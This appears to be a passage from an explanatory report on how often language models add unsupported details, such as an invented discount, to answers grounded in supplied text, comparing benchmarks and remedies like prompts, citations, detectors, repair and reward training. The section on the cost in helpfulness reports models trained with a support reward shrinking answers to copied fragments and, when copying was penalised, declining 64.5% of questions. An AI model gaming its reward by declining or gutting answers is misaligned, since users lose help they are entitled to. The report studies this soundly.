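Three of the tests from 2025 included nominally the same model, GPT-5. More than 10% of its summaries failed on Vectara's leaderboard, 30% of its answers failed FACTS Grounding, and 40% of ChatGPT's answers in the newsroom study contained an error. The tests differed in task, answer length, standard of support and who or what did the checking, so comparing GPT-5's result on one test with another model's result on a different test would mostly show differences between the tests.

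Comparisons between older and newer models need the same caution. GPT-4 had an error in 7.8% of its news summaries in RAGTruth, and GPT-5 had one in more than 10% of its summaries for Vectara, but the tests differed too much for these rates to show that GPT-5 is less faithful. RAGTruth's news articles averaged a few hundred words, while Vectara's articles run up to 32,000 tokens. People marked the errors in RAGTruth, and a detector marked them for Vectara.

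Comparisons within a single test are safer if the gap is larger than chance would produce. On RAGTruth's questions, GPT-4 clearly did better than the Llama and Mistral models, and its lead over GPT-3.5 is probably also real. The gap between Mistral 7B (38.2%) and Llama 2 13B (40.3%) is small enough to be due to chance. On FACTS Grounding, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are level, and both are well ahead of Grok 4.

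Vectara's set of articles is large enough that chance shifts Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% or Flash-Lite's 3.3% by less than one percentage point either way. That margin accounts only for the choice of articles. If HHEM scores one model's writing style more strictly than another's, using more articles won't correct the difference.

### The missing measurement

None of these sources separately measures how often current models add unsupported details to correct answers. The most recent, Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, comes closest to measuring invention alone, but it tests a different situation. Its results, published in August 2026, cover 204 questions about a figure that the document doesn't contain. A model passes if it doesn't make up evidence for the figure. GPT-5.5 passed 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, though it ran as an agent.

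Asking a model for a figure the text leaves out, such as the discount for yearly payment when the text gives only the monthly price, tests whether it admits that the figure is missing. A model could be excellent at this and still add an unsupported discount after correctly stating the monthly price. Nobody seems to have checked whether the two behaviors are related.

To measure additions properly, researchers would need to ask questions that the supplied text can answer, keep the answers that get the main point right, and count how many of those also contain an unsupported detail. RAGTruth's annotators separated baseless information from conflicts with the text, but they didn't record whether each response answered the question correctly.

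A company can measure how often its own chatbot adds unsupported details without a benchmark. It needs a few hundred real questions, the text given to the model and someone to read the answers. If a careful reader checks 300 correct answers and finds no additions, the true rate on questions of that kind is probably below 1%. If the reader finds additions in 15 of them, the rate is about 5% and is probably between 3% and 8%.

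## How additions can be reduced

A company that finds an invented discount in 5% of its chatbot's answers can rewrite the prompt, screen questions before the model answers them, check answers before customers see them, or retrain the model. Rewriting the prompt is the cheapest of these.

### Telling the model to add nothing

RAGTruth's prompt for questions required answers to be "strictly based" on the passages, but Niu and colleagues report at least one marked error in 29.1% of the answers. The prompt for restaurant descriptions included "Don't make up information", but 68.6% of the descriptions had an error. These instructions weren't enough to prevent errors by models from 2023. The corpus can't be used to tell whether they helped, because it has no answers for these two tasks written without them.

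Newer models also add details despite such instructions. In *The GDN-CC Dataset*, Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and three open-weight models rewrite citizens' contributions to a French national consultation so that each point made sense on its own. The prompt told the models to add nothing that the text didn't express. The researchers examined 100 rewrites that annotators had corrected, 25 from each model. Added analysis or conclusions made up 72% of the errors. For example, a rewrite could add a justification to a policy proposal when the citizen had given none. The sample left out rewrites that needed no correction, so the 72% doesn't show how often additions occur across all rewrites.

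A better prompt may reduce additions a little. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent that answers questions about a company's referral bonuses, a task close to the Standard plan example. A GPT-5.5 judge flagged 68.6% of the text answers from Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, before a software search for a better prompt and 58.6% after it. The judge flagged broken company rules as well as unsupported statements, so these aren't rates of additions alone.

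Adding instructions to a prompt can also make the problem worse. Commey tested small versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 on 30 questions with supplied text. Adding a set of generic rules to the prompt cut Qwen's passes from 26 to 9, while Llama's rose from 19 to 22. The same rules raised Qwen's passes on extracting data in a strict format from 4 to 22 out of 30. Guidance written to avoid any conflict with the instruction to use only the source still lowered passes on the supplied-text questions, to 21 for Qwen and 16 for Llama.

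An answer passed if it had a citation marker and certain expected words, even if it also included an invented discount. The experiment therefore shows that generic rules can disrupt a working prompt, but not that they cause additions.

### Requiring citations

A prompt can require a citation after every claim. The model then has to name a passage for any detail it adds, such as a discount, and a reader or a program can look up that passage. If nobody does, the requirement may achieve little, since the models tested by Abbas, Zia and Windridge cited passages for answers from memory about as often as for answers from the text. Commey looked for citations under all five prompts, so that study can't show what difference requiring them makes.

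More accurate citations may also make answers less useful. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Nelson Liu and colleagues that, in AI search engines, more precise citations went with more copying from the sources and with answers that people found less useful.

### Declining when the answer is missing

A small classifier can check whether the text contains an answer before the chat model starts writing. *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (Abbes, Prato and colleagues, 2025) describes several classifiers trained to do this. The best, RoBERTa-large, was right for 90.2% of questions in SQuAD v2, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. GPT-4o was right for 95.5% without special training. Llama 3.1 8B reached 91.1% after similar training but needed about fifteen times as much computation as RoBERTa-large.

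This check would help when a customer asks, "How much do I save by paying yearly?" The help page doesn't mention yearly payment, so the chatbot should say that it doesn't know. But the check can't help when the customer asks, "How much is the Standard plan?" The page answers that question, so the classifier should let it through. The classifier is given only the question and the page, and the model adds the unrequested discount afterwards.

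The check can also reject answerable questions by mistake, which leaves the customers who asked them without an answer.

Developers can instead train the chat model itself to decide when to decline. In *GRACE*, a model that answers when it should decline, or declines when it should answer, earns at most the 0.5 points for correct formatting. The model should answer the price question, so this part of the reward would not discourage it from adding the discount.

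### Choosing between two answers

A detector can help a system pick the better of two answers to the same question. Niu and colleagues tested this on 450 RAGTruth prompts, using their fine-tuned Llama 2 detector and pairs of models with similar error rates. They compared a random choice with two rules, one that took the answer with fewer flagged spans and one that accepted only an answer with none.

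| Pair of models | Faulty, random choice | Faulty, fewer flagged spans | Faulty, no flagged spans | Prompts with an answer that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 9.8% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 448 of 450 |
| Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B | 52.4% | 41.1% | 19.3% | 328 of 450 |

For the weaker pair, accepting only unflagged answers left 122 prompts without an answer. The loss may be smaller than it seems, because most of the missing answers would probably have been faulty. This rule produced about 63 faulty answers, while taking the answer with fewer flagged spans produced about 185. The difference is also 122, which suggests that nearly all the extra answers were faulty, though the match is partly luck because the system broke ties at random. Some of those answers may still have been useful, since a single bad detail was enough for an answer to count as faulty.

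The method requires a second answer to every question, and it fails if both answers contain the same addition. The test also favoured the detector, because it was trained on labels from the same annotators.

### Deleting or rewriting what a detector flags

A system can also repair an answer. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, took 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged and split them into claims. A language model checked each claim against the source. The researchers then compared deleting a rejected claim, replacing it with words from the source, and having a model rewrite it. If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the system fell back on a simpler repair or deleted the claim.

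| Repair | Claims kept | Answers still judged faulty by Qwen | Answers still judged faulty by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% |

Deletion removed the most errors but also the most text. In one answer, a claim combined an unsupported arrest date with a possible 15-year prison term, which the source did mention. Deletion removed both, whereas rewriting dropped the date and kept the prison term. Replacement sometimes went badly wrong, as when it swapped a claim about a restaurant's ambience for a complaint about its menu.

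The ranking of the three repairs is more reliable than the percentages. A third judge model, Gemma, produced the same ranking but marked more than 94% of the answers as faulty under every treatment. Nobody measured whether the repaired answers were still useful.

Many of the deletions may have been unnecessary. Annotators had marked as errors only 40% of the rejected claims that the researchers could match to the original annotations. The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that annotators had marked as clean. Some of these edits were probably justified, since Yu and colleagues found that the original annotators had missed many errors.

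*OSCAR* (2026) reports that its method reduced the amount of hallucinated text in answers to RAGTruth questions by 38.4%. The paper cites a rise in factual precision as evidence that the method doesn't simply delete content, but deleting unsupported claims would also raise precision.

Rewriting can introduce new errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks answers about heart disease and rewrites the claims it rejects, repeating the process if necessary. An audit counted 284 genuine errors in the first drafts and 49 in the final answers. The corrections had introduced 17 of the 49 remaining errors, which appeared in 32 of 1,920 answers (1.7%). The checker also rejected 27 claims in the final answers that had been correct from the start.

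A model can also revise its own answer, but the gains so far are modest. Xiong and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B feedback from their detector and had people judge 45 of its answers. The share with errors fell from 71.1% (32 answers) to 62.2% after a general warning, and to 55.6% (25 answers) when the feedback marked the suspect words. Stoianov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draft a reply, check it for unsupported claims and revise it, and the share of flagged answers fell from 17.5% to 15.8%.

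### Training with a reward for support

Training a model on human replies can teach it to state facts it has no source for, as happened with the hotel managers' replies to reviews. Stoianov and colleagues had the same problem with replies from support staff. Their checking program found full support in the available documents and customer records for only 74.8% of the 8,680 factual claims in those replies.

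They therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The core of the score was:

p × (0.3 + 0.7 × c)

Here p measures how well the evidence the agent looked up supports the answer's claims, and c measures how much of the staff member's verified information the answer covers. Suppose the staff member gave only the price of the Standard plan. "It costs £20 a month" would score 1. Adding the discount would leave one of the two claims unsupported, so p and the score would fall to 0.5. An answer that gave only the number of users would score 0.3. The full reward also penalised answers that broke company rules or missed the customer's need.

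The researchers compared the result with other agents on 500 real conversations:

| Agent | Text answers flagged | Conversations that got a text answer | Responses that addressed the customer's need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68.6% | 72.3% | 89.0% |
| Qwen, improved prompt | 58.6% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 71.7% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5, checking its own draft | 15.8% | 70.9% | 82.9% |
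| Qwen, fine-tuned on GPT-5.5's answers | 13.6% | 60.2% | 80.4% |
| Qwen, trained with the reward | 8.6% | 88.9% | 71.5% |

The "external knowledge" flag is especially relevant to invented discounts. The judge applied it to 6.0% of the fine-tuned agent's answers and 0.8% of the reward-trained agent's. Human reviewers then checked 800 live conversations with each agent and found unsupported facts, such as bonus amounts, deadlines and eligibility conditions, in 5.0% of the fine-tuned agent's answers and 0.6% of the reward-trained agent's. This is strong evidence because people checked real answers for the kind of detail that costs customers money. But it comes from one company testing its own system, in one language and with one base model.

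*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) proposes a simpler, all-or-nothing reward. An answer scores 1 if retrieved evidence supports everything in it and 0 otherwise. An answer that gives the right price but invents a discount would therefore score 0, the same as one that gives the wrong price.

Ordinary fine-tuning may also work if the training examples contain no additions. Lequeu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a small model, on rewrites that annotators had corrected, and found added analysis in only 2% of 100 new rewrites. They report 19% for GPT-4.1, but it isn't clear what this is a share of. Their earlier sample of 100 rewrites included only 25 from GPT-4.1, all of which had needed correction. If the 19% means 19 of those 25, divided by the full 100, it isn't comparable with the 2%.

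### The cost in helpfulness

A model can avoid unsupported claims by writing less. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with a reward equal to the share of its sentences that the given passages supported. On questions that call for long answers, this share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The share of text copied from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the score for including the expected answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. A short sentence copied from a help page would be ideal for a simple question about a price, but it is a poor answer to a question that requires several facts and an explanation.

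Penalising copying led the model to decline 64.5% of the questions, up from 6.1% before training. Pham and colleagues then tried crediting each sentence separately, and only if it was in the model's own words, added information that wasn't in the question and was supported by the passages. Across four models and five sets of questions, this lowered the error rate in the sentences that models wrote themselves by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by a median of 46%. Two judge models rated these answers about as good as those from before training.

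Stoianov and colleagues found a similar conflict when they tried simpler rewards. When they rewarded the agent only for supported answers, the judge flagged 24.8% of its answers, but only 61.8% addressed the customer's need. When they rewarded it for covering the staff's verified information, 86.8% addressed the need, but the judge flagged 76.7%.

The final agent also scored worse than the fine-tuned one on addressing customers' needs. But in a live trial, it closed 84.4% of conversations without a human, versus 82.2% for the fine-tuned agent. Its lower score apparently mattered little in practice, though some customers may have left with their problem unsolved.

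Strict checking can also remove reasonable inferences. "Twelve months on the Standard plan cost £240" follows from the monthly price, but a checker that looks for a matching sentence might delete it. In the cardiology study, an audit found 11 claims that were medically defensible but that the guidelines did not support. The system typically weakened such claims until they passed its check. Lequeu's fine-tuned model rarely added anything, but 12% of its rewrites misrepresented the original, mostly by oversimplifying it.

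### Which remedies would have caught the discount

Telling the model to use only the help page might have made the discount less likely, but there would have been no check that the model did so. The price question would have passed the check for answerable questions. Requiring a citation would have shown that the discount was unsupported only if someone had opened the cited page and looked for it.

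Choosing between two answers would have worked if the detector flagged the discount and the other answer didn't include it. If 5% of answers mention the discount and the two answers are independent, both will mention it for about one question in 400. Two answers from the same model are unlikely to be independent, though, so the real rate would probably be higher.

Deleting the flagged claim would be the most direct fix, but the result depends on how the software splits the sentence into claims. The splitter used by Mulakkayala and colleagues treated the arrest date and the prison sentence as one claim, even though "and" joined them. If it treated the discount answer the same way, deletion would remove the price too. Rewriting could keep the price, but it might turn "you get 10% off" into "you may get a discount", which the page doesn't support either.

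Rewarding a model during training for statements the given text supports would make additions such as an invented discount rarer, but it would not catch the ones that remain. A company that can afford it could also check the trained model's answers with a detector, since the agent trained by Stoianov and colleagues still stated some unsupported facts.

If the company really does offer 10% off, these remedies would hide a useful fact from customers, so the company should add the offer to the help page. Stoianov and colleagues similarly looked for facts that support staff had stated but the documents lacked, and editors added the missing rules, such as how long a status update takes. Giving the model more text may do little by itself, however. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 all of the documents at once, the share of flagged answers fell only from 17.5% to 17.1%.
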